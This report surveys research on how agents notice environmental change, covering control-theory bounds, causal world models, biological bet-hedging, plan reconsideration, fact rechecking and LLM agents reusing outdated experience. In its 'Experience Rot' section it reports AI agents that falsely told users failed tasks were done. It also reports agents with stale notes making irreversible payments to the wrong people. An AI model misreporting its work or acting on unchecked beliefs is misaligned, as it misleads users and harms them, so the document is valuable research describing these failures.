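Touchette and Lloyd prove that a blind agent can never remove more entropy by choosing its action at random than by always taking the best single action. For example, if the switch starts down with probability 0.9 and a blind agent tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it, the switch is equally likely to finish up or down, and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1.

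The agent needs to know the switch's position because it can only flip the switch or leave it alone, and both actions preserve its uncertainty, as a shelf with *a* = 1 preserves a gap. If it could push the switch down, it would succeed from either position without looking. Pushing leads to the same final position from both starting positions, much as a shelf with *a* = 0.9 shrinks every gap. An engineer who wants a robot to work without feedback can therefore look for actions that have the same good result from many starting points.

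At the other extreme, every available action may increase uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences between starting points grow exponentially. If every action stretches these differences by at least a factor of 2^λ per step, the agent needs at least λ bits of information per step to stop the entropy from rising. This matches the data-rate theorem, with λ in place of log₂(a). In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they simulated one such system, the logistic map, a simple equation that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. They switched feedback on at step 50, and it held the number close to its target. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned at once, despite a hundred steps of successful control.

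An agent can reduce entropy without achieving what anyone wanted. If its sensor is wrong every time, the agent leaves the switch alone whenever it is up and flips it up whenever it is down. The final position is perfectly predictable and always wrong. Touchette and Lloyd count this agent as optimal by their measure, because it removes one bit of entropy for each bit of information it gets. An agent with a wrong goal could do equally well. The bound sets the minimum information needed to steer a system reliably, and that minimum is the same wherever the agent steers it.

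As stated, the bound covers one action. In repeated control, a second measurement may partly repeat the first. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, summarise a result that counts only the new information at each step:

entropy removed by information at step k ∝ I(X_k; C_k | C_1, …, C_{k−1})

The bar means "given", so the formula leaves out whatever the agent's earlier actions already reflected. For example, a robot doesn't get ten times the benefit from reading the same stock sheet ten times.

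### What an agent must know to cope with a change

Information about a change is useful only if the agent knows what to do with it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things influence which others, so the agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

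In their setting, the agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes the environment, such as fixing one of its variables at a certain value. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. If its regret is zero under every shift in a large family, an observer who knows only its decisions can reconstruct the causal relations among everything that affects its score, and the probabilities involved. If its regret is small, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ. The result holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions that require finely tuned probabilities.

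The reconstruction finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the battery shelf always stays in aisle 2 when the day crew works, but the night crew moves it to aisle 5 with a probability q that the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot that the night crew was on duty with probability p, and the day crew otherwise. The robot scores a point if it goes to the right aisle. The shelf is in aisle 5 with probability p · q, so a robot that makes the best decision will switch to aisle 5 when p · q passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.8. The observer can therefore infer from the robot's choices that the night crew moves the shelf four times out of five, whether or not anyone wrote this into its software.

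Richens and Everitt regard the theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such shift.

The robot's success in this example depends on what the observer tells it. The theorem concerns a policy of the form

π(d | o, σ)

which gives the probability of decision d when the agent observes o and the shift is σ. The agent receives σ as an input, so in effect someone tells it what has changed. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But the doctor in this example knows about the treatment. If nobody had mentioned it, the same medical knowledge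 could have led to confident mistakes.

The assumption makes the theorem apply more widely in one respect. An agent that copes with shifts without being told about them also satisfies the theorem's conditions, because it could be given σ and ignore it. Richens and Everitt conclude that any knowledge needed for known shifts is also needed for unknown ones. This seems right, but unknown shifts can require further knowledge. A robot that knows the night crew's habits perfectly will still drive to aisle 2 if it believes the day crew was on duty.

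The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Choosing an aisle or labelling a photograph can meet this condition, but restocking a shelf over several days can't, because today's delivery changes tomorrow's stock. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that build up through the agent's own actions, as in the drift model. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025, but the agent in their extension still receives the shift as an input.

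A second theorem concerns agents whose actions do change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of smaller ones. Its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent. Suppose δ applies to every goal with up to n successive parts. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of this estimate is at most:

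√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The observer again gives the robot an either-or choice. Suppose the robot's gripper holds on to a box with probability 0.8. Pressing the left button commits the robot to a goal of at most k successful grips in a long series, and pressing the right one commits it to more than k. As k rises, the robot will switch from the right button to the left, and the value of k at the switch reveals how reliable its gripper is. With δ at 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.19 if n is 11 and 0.06 if n is 101. An agent that is good at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model. An agent whose goals concern only the next state need not contain one, and Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't recover any useful estimate from its choices.

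Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and that the environment's probabilities never change. Their theorem is about new goals in the same world. Before the staff moved the shelf, the robot could have met every condition and had an excellent model of the warehouse. After the move, its behaviour would still contain that model, which would now be wrong. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

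The two theorems show that competent agents must know a lot about how the world works, but neither gives a reason to expect an agent to notice when that changes.

### Finding out which world one is in

Yamin and colleagues removed the assumption that someone tells the agent which environment it is in. Their agent sees only what happens to it and has a memory that summarises this history. Suppose two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there. If the agent's memory is the same in both, it will act the same way, so it must do badly in at least one. An agent that does well enough in both must therefore reach that point with a different memory in each.

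They tested this in a small grid world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach. In one version of the world the controls are normal, and in the other "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. Nothing in the corridor reveals which version it is in. They trained each type of agent eight times, with these average success rates:

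| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Recurrent memory of past positions | 75% |
| Recurrent memory of past positions and actions | 78% |
| Short record of recent positions and actions | 88% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |
| Recurrent memory, and told which version it is in | 78% |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing the same direction. The trained one did worse because its training on the two versions conflicted, and it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The results support the claim that this task requires memory. It is less clear how hard it is to identify the version, because the recurrent agent that was told which version it was in did no better than the best recurrent agent that wasn't. Training difficulties probably caused at least some of the recurrent agents' failures.

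Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict which version of the world each agent was in from its internal state. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than guessing. After the agents had entered an arm and returned, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for those with memory and still 50% accurate for the one without. The agents with memory learned which world they were in by acting and seeing where they ended up, which an agent in an open loop can't do.

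However, the controls never change during an episode. The agents have to identify an unfamiliar world, but they never have to give up a correct conclusion because the world has changed. A robot that finds the shelf on its first day and remembers the location would pass such a test, but it could still go to the wrong aisle on the morning after the move.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the problem of change. Its theorems cover agents that see only part of their environment and must perform well on average, rather than on every task. The tasks are bets on what will happen after a sequence of actions. Opposite bets can be correct in different "regimes", even when the agent's latest observation is the same. Nayebi proves that an agent can't do well on average if its memory often fails to distinguish such regimes.

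The limit depends on how much the right bet matters. Suppose an outcome has at least an 80% chance in one regime and at most a 20% chance in another. If the agent's average regret is 3% of the best achievable success rate, then at most 8% of the comparisons can be cases where the regimes require opposite bets but the agent has the same memory in both. That share approaches zero as the agent's regret does.

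Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that a successful agent must keep track of change, but it applies only to changes that the evaluation includes. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. A robot that has worked only in warehouses where the shelves stay put can have a perfect record without being able to notice that a shelf has moved. His result on recovering the probabilities of a fully observed environment also assumes that those probabilities stay fixed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, so a general agent must still learn about its world under either condition.

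*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that plans using a joint belief about the current state of its world and which shift, if any, has taken place. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% probability that the staff have moved the shelf and put the damaged-goods rack in its place. Its camera reads the label correctly 95% of the time and otherwise confuses the two labels. When it reads "damaged goods", the probability of a move rises to 16%. A second such reading would raise it to 78%, and a third to 99%, if the camera's mistakes are independent. If dirt on the lens causes the same mistake every time, the later readings add no information.

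The robot can reach these conclusions only because its initial probability of a move was above zero. If that probability had been zero, no reading could have raised it, and the robot would have attributed every unexpected reading to a camera error.

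## When can an agent do without checking, and when does checking pay?

Checking for changes takes time, energy and equipment, and some organisms manage without it. They rely on bet-hedging, in which genetically identical individuals behave differently in the same conditions, so that some suit whatever conditions come next. Bet-hedging is the best counterexample to the idea that pursuing a goal requires detecting errors.

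Suppose an annual plant grows in a place where 80% of years are wet, and nothing reveals in advance which years those will be. A seed that germinates in a wet year leaves three new seeds, and a seed that germinates in a dry year dies without leaving any. A dormant seed survives either kind of year. If a share g of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds multiplies by 1 + 2g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one. The long-run growth per year is the geometric mean of these factors, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs:

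(1 + 2g)^0.8 · (1 − g)^0.2

| Share that germinates | Wet year | Dry year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 40% | × 1.8 | × 0.6 | × 1.44 |
| 70% | × 2.4 | × 0.3 | × 1.58 |
| 90% | × 2.8 | × 0.1 | × 1.44 |
| All | × 3 | × 0 | extinction |
| All in wet years, none in dry | × 3 | × 1 | × 2.41 |

The population grows fastest in the long run, by 58% a year, if a fixed 70% of the seeds germinate each year, although no seed senses anything. If every seed germinated, a single year would on average leave 2.4 seeds for each one instead of about 2. But the first dry year would kill them all, and the chance of 20 years without a dry one is about 1%.

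The last row describes a plant that senses without error which years will be wet. It grows about 50% more than the best blind plant, so sensing would be worthwhile only if the equipment for it reduced growth by less than a third.

### What sensing is worth

Microbes face the same choice. They can switch between states at random, or they can sense their surroundings and switch in response, which requires machinery that slows their growth. Friedman, McCarthy and Rachinskii (2014), in *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment*, describe an earlier mathematical model that compared these strategies. In its simplest version, each environment lasts τ hours on average and suits one state best, and a microbe in any other state grows more slowly by D per hour. If a sensing microbe switches instantly, sensing pays as long as it slows growth by less than

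(1 + ln(D · τ / 2) + I) / τ per hour

where I is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the sequence of environments. If two environments alternate, I is 0. With D at 1, sensing is then worth a cost of up to 0.26 per hour when environments last 10 hours, 0.049 when they last 100, and 0.007 when they last 1,000. The longer the world stays the same, the less it pays to keep a sensor running. If any of three environments could come next with equal probability, I is about 1.1, and the limit for 100-hour environments rises from 0.049 to 0.060. (The formula is an approximation for environments that last long enough for the population to adjust to each one.)

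Random switching works best when its rate matches the rate at which the world changes. If two environments alternate and each lasts 100 hours on average, each microbe should have about a 1% chance per hour of switching to the other state. Most of those that switch will be in the wrong state for the current environment, but they are the ones that multiply when the environment changes.

A crude sensor may be worth the resources it uses where a precise one isn't, because a little information can bring much of the possible gain. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) models populations with two states in an environment that also has two, and compares growth with how much information an individual's state carries about the environment. In the symmetric case, an individual that is in the better state for its environment half the time carries no information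 and gains nothing over chance. Being in the better state 75% of the time takes 0.19 bits and brings half of the possible gain. Being in it 90% of the time takes 0.53 bits and brings 80% of the gain, and the remaining 20% takes almost as much information again.

### Where the errors go

Bet-hedging succeeds for the population through the failure of many individuals. In each dry year, the 70% of the plant's seeds that germinate die, and in each wet year the 30% that stay dormant miss a chance to triple. No seed detects or corrects its mistake. However, plants whose seeds germinate too readily or not readily enough leave fewer descendants, so over many generations the share that germinates comes to reflect how often wet years occur. The deaths of badly matched seeds correct the lineage, as an error signal would correct a single agent.

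That correction can be slow. Suppose the climate changes and only 40% of years are wet. A population in which 70% of seeds still germinate will shrink by about 31% a year, whereas one in which 10% germinate would stay about the same size. The population's survival depends on whether it contains plants with a lower germination rate and how quickly they replace the rest. The inherited rate is much like an outdated belief, except that it concerns how often wet years occur rather than whether this year is wet.

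Bet-hedging is a good counterexample to the self-detection claim because no individual detects anything. It is a weaker counterexample to the signal claim because information about past failures reaches the process that sets the germination rate.

The plant's strategy is also hard to transfer to a single agent. Suppose the battery shelf is in aisle 2 on 80% of days and in aisle 5 on the rest. If the warehouse robot copied the plant and sent 70% of its boxes to aisle 2 and 30% to aisle 5, on average 62% of them would reach the shelf. If it sent them all to aisle 2, 80% would. Hedging helps the plant because its surviving seeds multiply, so a single year with no survivors would end its line. Batteries don't multiply, so a day when every box goes to the wrong aisle loses only that day's boxes. The manager of a large fleet could imitate natural selection by giving robots different habits and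 copying the habits of the most successful, but someone would have to count the batteries on the shelf to identify those robots, which is an external check.

### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent that receives information about the world has to decide how often to rethink its plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines the assumptions its deliberation rests on.

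Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest possible score. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's movements, and how long the agent took to make a plan. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering it, while a "cautious" agent replanned at every step.

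Bold agents did better when planning was slow, because the cautious ones spent so much time planning. As the world changed faster, bold agents did worse, because a hole was more likely to vanish while they were on their way to it. A bold agent that replanned only when its target vanished did better than the cautious agents at every rate of change. It had to monitor only whether the target, on which its whole plan depended, still existed.

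These agents always knew where every hole was without having to look. The experiments therefore measured the burden of thinking but not of looking. A bold agent that kept walking towards a vanished hole had the information it needed but wasn't using it. The warehouse robot is worse off, since it can't find out whether the shelf is still in aisle 2 until it gets there or someone tells it. Still, the results suggest that it should read the label before it unloads, but doesn't need to survey the whole warehouse before each movement.

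In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent interrupted its work to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan.

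Commitment helped most at intermediate rates of change. In a slow world, the agent usually had time to reconsider, so it gained little by not reconsidering. As the world sped up, each pause to think did more harm. At still higher rates the advantage of commitment shrank, because the agent could finish only a few of the available tasks and lost more by ignoring a better one. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate, although at the slowest and fastest rates the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

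A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose the right degree of commitment in advance. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose for itself. Their agent keeps heading for its current hole as long as

distance to the hole < average distance to a point on the grid / expected number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have probably appeared since it last reconsidered. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the agent expects that two holes have appeared. It will reconsider if its target is 8 steps away, since a new hole may well be closer, but it will carry on if the target is only 3 steps away.

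When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both bold and cautious agents at every rate of change. Bold agents beat cautious ones until the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, after which cautious agents did better. When planning took four time steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning was slow. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during slow planning, so the plan is more likely to be out of date when it is ready.

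The adaptive agent had the same perfect view of the present as the others. It also knew how often holes appeared, a rate that stayed constant during each run. If that rate had risen tenfold without its knowledge, the agent would have kept reconsidering at the old pace. Letting an agent decide when to reconsider therefore makes it also depend on a belief about how fast the world changes, and that belief can become out of date.

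Designers of present-day agents still face this problem. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) offers a "threshold theory" of commitment to plans. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, lists as an open question how long an agent should act before it observes and replans. A robot that commits to a long sequence of movements reacts slowly if something bumps into it, but replanning after every small movement takes a lot of computation and may make the robot hesitant. The survey suggests that the interval should vary with the task. A robot arm moving through empty space can go longer without checking than one that is touching something or about to do something irreversible. On that view, the warehouse robot could drive down the aisle with few checks, but should look carefully before it leaves batteries on a rack that a lorry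 will empty.

### Late alarms and false alarms

In Tileworld, no agent saw a hole that wasn't there, but real sensors make mistakes, so an agent that relies on them has to decide how much evidence of a change it needs before it responds. If it responds to weak evidence, it will often react to changes that haven't happened, but if it waits for strong evidence, it will keep acting on an outdated belief until that evidence arrives.

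Suppose the warehouse robot's camera, still right 95% of the time and with independent mistakes, reads the label at the end of aisle 2 once per delivery. The robot calls a clerk after a fixed number of "damaged goods" readings in a row:

| Readings required in a row | Average deliveries until a false alarm | Average deliveries until it reports a real move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.2 |
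| 3 | 8,420 | 3.3 |

Each extra reading the robot requires makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays a real alarm by about one delivery. A worse camera makes the choice much harder. If the camera is right only 70% of the time, the robot needs five readings in a row to cut false alarms to one in about 590 deliveries, and it then takes 16 or 17 deliveries to report a real move.

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often the world changes. If the staff move the shelf once every 1,000 deliveries, requiring two readings is best when a lost load is between about 2 and 43 times as bad as a false alarm. If they move it once every 100 deliveries, the range falls to 0.2 to 4.3 times. So when a lost load is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should wait for a second reading in the first warehouse but call the clerk at once in the second. These calculations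 also assume that every late delivery is equally bad. Waiting would do more harm in surroundings that amplify errors, as in the drift model with a above 1.

Organisms face this trade-off when they respond to signs of danger. In *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals*, Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues (2012) modelled organisms that can enter a protected state, in which they reproduce more slowly but survive stress better. A signal tends to precede stress, but either can occur without the other. Each organism inherits one probability of entering the protected state after a signal and another of entering it without one.

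When a signal preceded every episode of stress but many signals were false alarms, the fastest-growing populations responded only some of the time. They responded more often when the signal was more reliable. When every signal was genuine but some stress came without warning, some organisms in the fastest-growing populations protected themselves even without a signal. Whether to protect themselves mattered less when stress killed fewer of the unprotected. Populations whose signals include false alarms and also miss some stress can therefore do best by combining sensing with bet-hedging.

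For example, suppose the plant gets a forecast that is right 90% of the time in both wet and dry years. If all its seeds germinated whenever the forecast was for rain, the first false forecast of rain would wipe them out. In this climate, such a forecast comes in one year out of 50 on average. The best response is for 96% of the seeds to germinate after a forecast of rain while 4% stay dormant, and for none to germinate after a forecast of drought. The population then grows by a factor of 2.03 a year, compared with 1.58 without a forecast and 2.41 with a perfect one.

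Responding late can be better than responding immediately, even when the sensor makes no mistakes. Friedman and colleagues modeled microbes that stop growing for a while after they switch state. When conditions varied at random, the population grew fastest if the microbes waited until conditions had moved some way past the point where the other state became better. Conditions that had only just passed that point often moved back, so an immediate switch could cause two pauses in growth for almost no gain. The advantage of waiting disappeared when the pause was close to zero, and if the microbes also switched slowly, starting early was best. Waiting also didn't help when conditions rose and fell in a regular cycle.

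If the warehouse robot needs an hour to redraw its map, and the staff often put the shelf back the same afternoon, it may likewise do better to keep the old map for a while. But it shouldn't go on unloading batteries onto the damaged-goods rack. It can set the boxes aside while it waits, which avoids most of the damage whether or not the change is permanent.

### Which beliefs are worth rechecking?

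So far the robot has had only one belief to check. An AI agent may rely on dozens of stored facts, any of which could have become false since the agent last used it, and every recheck takes time from its task. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) built a system that decides which facts to check and when.

They model each fact as something that can stop being true and later become true again. At each step, a true fact becomes false at a rate λ, and a false one becomes true again at a rate μ. If q(0) is the probability that the fact was stale when the agent last had evidence about it, the probability s steps later is

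q(s) = q∞ + (q(0) − q∞) · e^(−(λ + μ) · s)

where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ) is the level at which the probability eventually settles. For the fastest-changing facts in their main experiment, λ was 0.006 and μ was 0.020, so q∞ is 0.006 / 0.026, or 23%. If the agent has just confirmed such a fact, q(0) is 0. The probability that it is stale is then 5% after 10 steps, 17% after 50 and 21% after 100. If facts never became true again, it would be 45% after 100 steps and would go on rising towards certainty.

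A high probability that a fact is stale isn't enough to make a recheck worthwhile. Let L be the loss if the agent relies on the fact when it is false, and G the gain it misses if it ignores the fact when it is true. The value of finding out is

min( q · L, (1 − q) · G )

Suppose the robot would lose 10 boxes by relying on a stale location, and would miss the chance to deliver 5 by ignoring a correct one. If q, the probability that the shelf has moved, is 21%, relying on the location loses 2.1 boxes on average and ignoring it loses about 4. The robot would therefore rely on it, and finding out whether the shelf has moved would save those 2.1 boxes. The value of finding out is highest when q is one third, and falls to zero when the robot is certain either way, because another look wouldn't change what it does.

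ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer is likely to stay useful, with a discount that depends on location. It then divides by the number of actions the check would take. The agent makes the check only if the result exceeds a "wage", a running estimate of what an action used for checking should be worth. The wage rises when the agent is using up its allowance of checks and falls when it isn't.

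The agent also learns from its ordinary work. When it takes a path that its notes describe as open, it finds out whether the path is still open. Facts that it uses often therefore need few special checks, and it can spend most of its checking budget on facts it rarely uses. When a fact turns out to be false, ERRAND records the new value but keeps the old one in case it becomes true again.

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, in a simulated world of sites, paths and characters. The agent began with a briefing of 26 facts, all true at the start, and carried out tasks for 2,000 steps while paths closed and requirements changed without notice. When it never made special checks, it succeeded on 86% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, and on only 6% of those that relied on a stale one. The table compares several ways of using an allowance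 of 12 checking actions per 100 steps:

| Policy | Success rate | Steps spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| No special checks | 51.1% | 0% |
| Hide stale facts, using perfect knowledge of which are stale | 53.8% | 0% |
| Check facts at random | 60.8% | 10.6% |
| Check facts on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 10.8% |
| Check the most doubtful fact whenever the allowance permits | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 10.9% |

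Checking at random or on a schedule worked almost as well as always checking the most doubtful fact. ERRAND spent about the same number of steps on checks, but its success rate was 10 points higher. When Wu and colleagues removed the limit on checks, ERRAND still spent 11% of its steps on them. The agent that always checked the most doubtful fact spent 71%, and its success rate was 4.5 points lower than ERRAND's had been under the limit.

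Knowing exactly which stored facts were stale raised an agent's success rate by less than 3 points. Only about 3% of the stored facts it used were stale, compared with 12% for ERRAND, and it did better than ERRAND on the steps where it still used a stored fact. But it didn't know what had replaced the stale facts. This counts against the claim that detecting failures is enough, even when the agent has the right goal. If the robot knows only that the shelf is no longer in aisle 2, it can avoid the damaged-goods rack, but it still can't deliver the batteries.

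On steps where the agent used a stored fact, ERRAND's lead over always checking the most doubtful fact was only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Much of its overall lead must therefore have come from elsewhere, including occasions when it avoided using a stale fact at all. With a model half the size, its overall lead fell from 10 points to 2.

ERRAND's estimates of which facts were likely to be stale mattered more than any other component. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with poorly calibrated ones, the success rate fell by 13 points, although the agent made about as many checks. In a second simulated world, they compared ERRAND with a policy that rechecked each kind of fact on a schedule based on published estimates of how long such facts last. When the world changed slowly, the two did about equally well, with the scheduled policy succeeding on 68% of steps and ERRAND on 70%.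 When the world changed ten times as fast, ERRAND still succeeded on 67.5% of steps, but the scheduled policy fell to 47% because its schedule was outdated. A policy that always checked the most doubtful fact succeeded on 62.5%.

In ERRAND, a separate program, rather than the language model, decides when the model's beliefs are in doubt. It uses simple arithmetic and evidence from the results of the agent's actions. As with the tests that save some coding agents from their errors, whether this is self-detection depends on what counts as part of the agent. Either way, the experiment supports the signal claim but doesn't show that the model itself must detect its errors.

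ERRAND was also tested on an easier task than many agents will face. The agent could check each fact in the briefing by going to the right place and trying it, and Wu and colleagues did not test facts that an agent had gathered for itself. ERRAND can also schedule checks only for beliefs that someone has listed as things that might change, such as "the battery shelf is in aisle 2". If a robot's list leaves out "nobody throws away what is on this rack", the robot may recheck every other belief it has and still lose the batteries.

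## What happens when AI agents act on out-of-date beliefs?

An agent with long experience can be slower to correct a belief than a beginner. Suppose a sensor has given 100 readings of 0 when the quantity it measures jumps to 10. If an agent's estimate is the average of all its readings, it will have reached only 0.9 ten readings later, because the hundred old readings outweigh the ten new ones. After a thousand readings of 0, it would have reached only 0.1. Another agent gives each new reading a weight of 0.2, so its estimate moves a fifth of the way towards every reading. After the same ten readings it will have reached

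10 · (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 8.9

however many readings of 0 came before.

The average is still the better estimate in a world that never changes. If each reading has a random error with a typical size of 1, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.1, and the faster estimate by 0.33. An agent therefore has to give up some accuracy in a stable world to keep up with changes when they happen.

AI agents built on language models keep conversation histories, notes and scripts so they can reuse what worked before. Experience can slow their corrections in a similar way, even though they don't average these records.

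### Tools that change without notice

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built three small services for agents to use: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored the people at an event under "attendees" and the other under "guests". The highest priority in the task list was 1 in one version and 4 in the other. The changes were silent because the services accepted requests in the old form and replied as they would to correct ones. If an agent used "attendees" after the change to "guests", the calendar would store an event with no participants.

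An agent could discover a change by searching the current documentation before acting. It could also do a read-back, which means checking the state of the world after an action, in this case by looking up the stored event.

The experiment had three arms. In two of them, the agent first completed a similar task, and the researchers kept only runs in which it succeeded. The final task then used either the same version of the service, so that the agent's experience was valid, or the other version, so that it was outdated. In the third arm, the agent had no earlier task. The six models were mostly small or fast ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, so the success rates may not carry over to the strongest models:

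| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: a field or value changed, and only the documentation lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: a field or value changed, and the tool's definition lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: a number changed its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

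With incomplete documentation, an agent could read that priority was a number from 1 to 4, but not which end was the highest. Experienced agents had learned what the numbers meant on an earlier version from the request for their earlier task. Agents without experience had to guess, and got about half of their first attempts right. Agents with outdated experience got the first attempt wrong every time. The published rates imply that after a wrong first attempt, both groups recovered about equally often, in a little over a fifth of runs. In this condition, then, outdated experience did harm by making first attempts wrong more often, not by making agents worse at catching mistakes.

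When the documentation was complete, agents with experience also worked less carefully. Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it in at most 6% of runs. Some failed even though the definition supplied with the tool listed the new field. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field it had used before, but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

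Agents made this mistake even when they hadn't read outdated documentation. Xu and colleagues examined 144 runs in which the calendar had renamed a field or restructured its requests. In 135 of them, the agent had finished the earlier task without looking anything up, and 61% of those agents began the final task with the old field. The agents also didn't seem to recognize when their experience was outdated. In their reasoning before the first attempt, they referred to the earlier task in 24% of the runs where it was a good guide and 25% of the runs where it wasn't.

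Success depended mostly on whether the agent checked the result. When the tool's definition listed the current fields or values, or a number had changed its meaning, 97 runs began with an outdated request and the agent then read the result back; 94 of them succeeded. Of the 184 runs that began with an outdated request and had no such check, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash was no better than the others at anticipating the change, and it used the old form in 88% of its first attempts. But it read the result back every time, which exposed the mistake, and it succeeded in every run. MiniMax-M3 never read the result back and succeeded in 5% of its runs.

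In nearly all the failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done. With outdated experience, it did this in 347 of 348 failed runs when the documentation was complete and in 92% of failed runs when it was incomplete. A user who relied on these reports would have had no reason to check the calendar.

### More experience and other kinds of memory

The problem grew with experience, as it does for the agent that averages its readings. With complete documentation, agents succeeded in 46% of final tasks when the conversation contained one outdated task, 33% when it contained three, and 26% when it contained ten. The share of agents that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

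Xu and colleagues also tested tasks that an agent could hardly do without its memory. In one example, the user introduced two people as "my review panel" in an earlier task, then asked the agent to invite the panel in the final one. Agents without experience of the earlier task succeeded in only 3% to 10% of cases, so deleting all experience would not have solved the problem. When the experience stayed in the conversation, a change of version lowered success from 100% to 47%. Success fell from 99% to 72% when the agent had written a memory file instead, and from 91% to 61% when it had saved a reusable script with a note. The agents still invited the right people but used the old field.

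*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) reports an even steeper fall in a much larger set of tasks. Ren and Zhang gave agents tasks in simulated applications and silently changed the databases halfway through a series of attempts. In one example, a user asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number, pays, and saves the recipient's details. If the number later passes to someone else, an agent that reuses those details will pay a stranger.

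On 700 tasks, agents that retrieved their old notes succeeded 83% of the time before the change and 18% after it. Agents without memory succeeded 69% of the time after the change. Agents with notes also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while those without memory took one. The notes matched the request and were accurate when the agents wrote them, but searching for the most similar note doesn't test whether it is still true.

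### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to help agents with outdated experience. The table shows the success rate with complete documentation and the average number of language model calls per task. Agents with valid experience needed 2.9 calls.

| Added to help the agent | Success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice that the service has been updated | 50% | 3.9 |
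| An instruction to read the documentation first, in the agent's standing instructions | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| The service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The update notice barely helped. It told agents that the service had changed and where to find details, but not what had changed. Earlier in this report, a message about each move of the battery shelf seemed like it could replace an error signal. For these agents, the message would have to name the new aisle and probably arrive with the delivery order.

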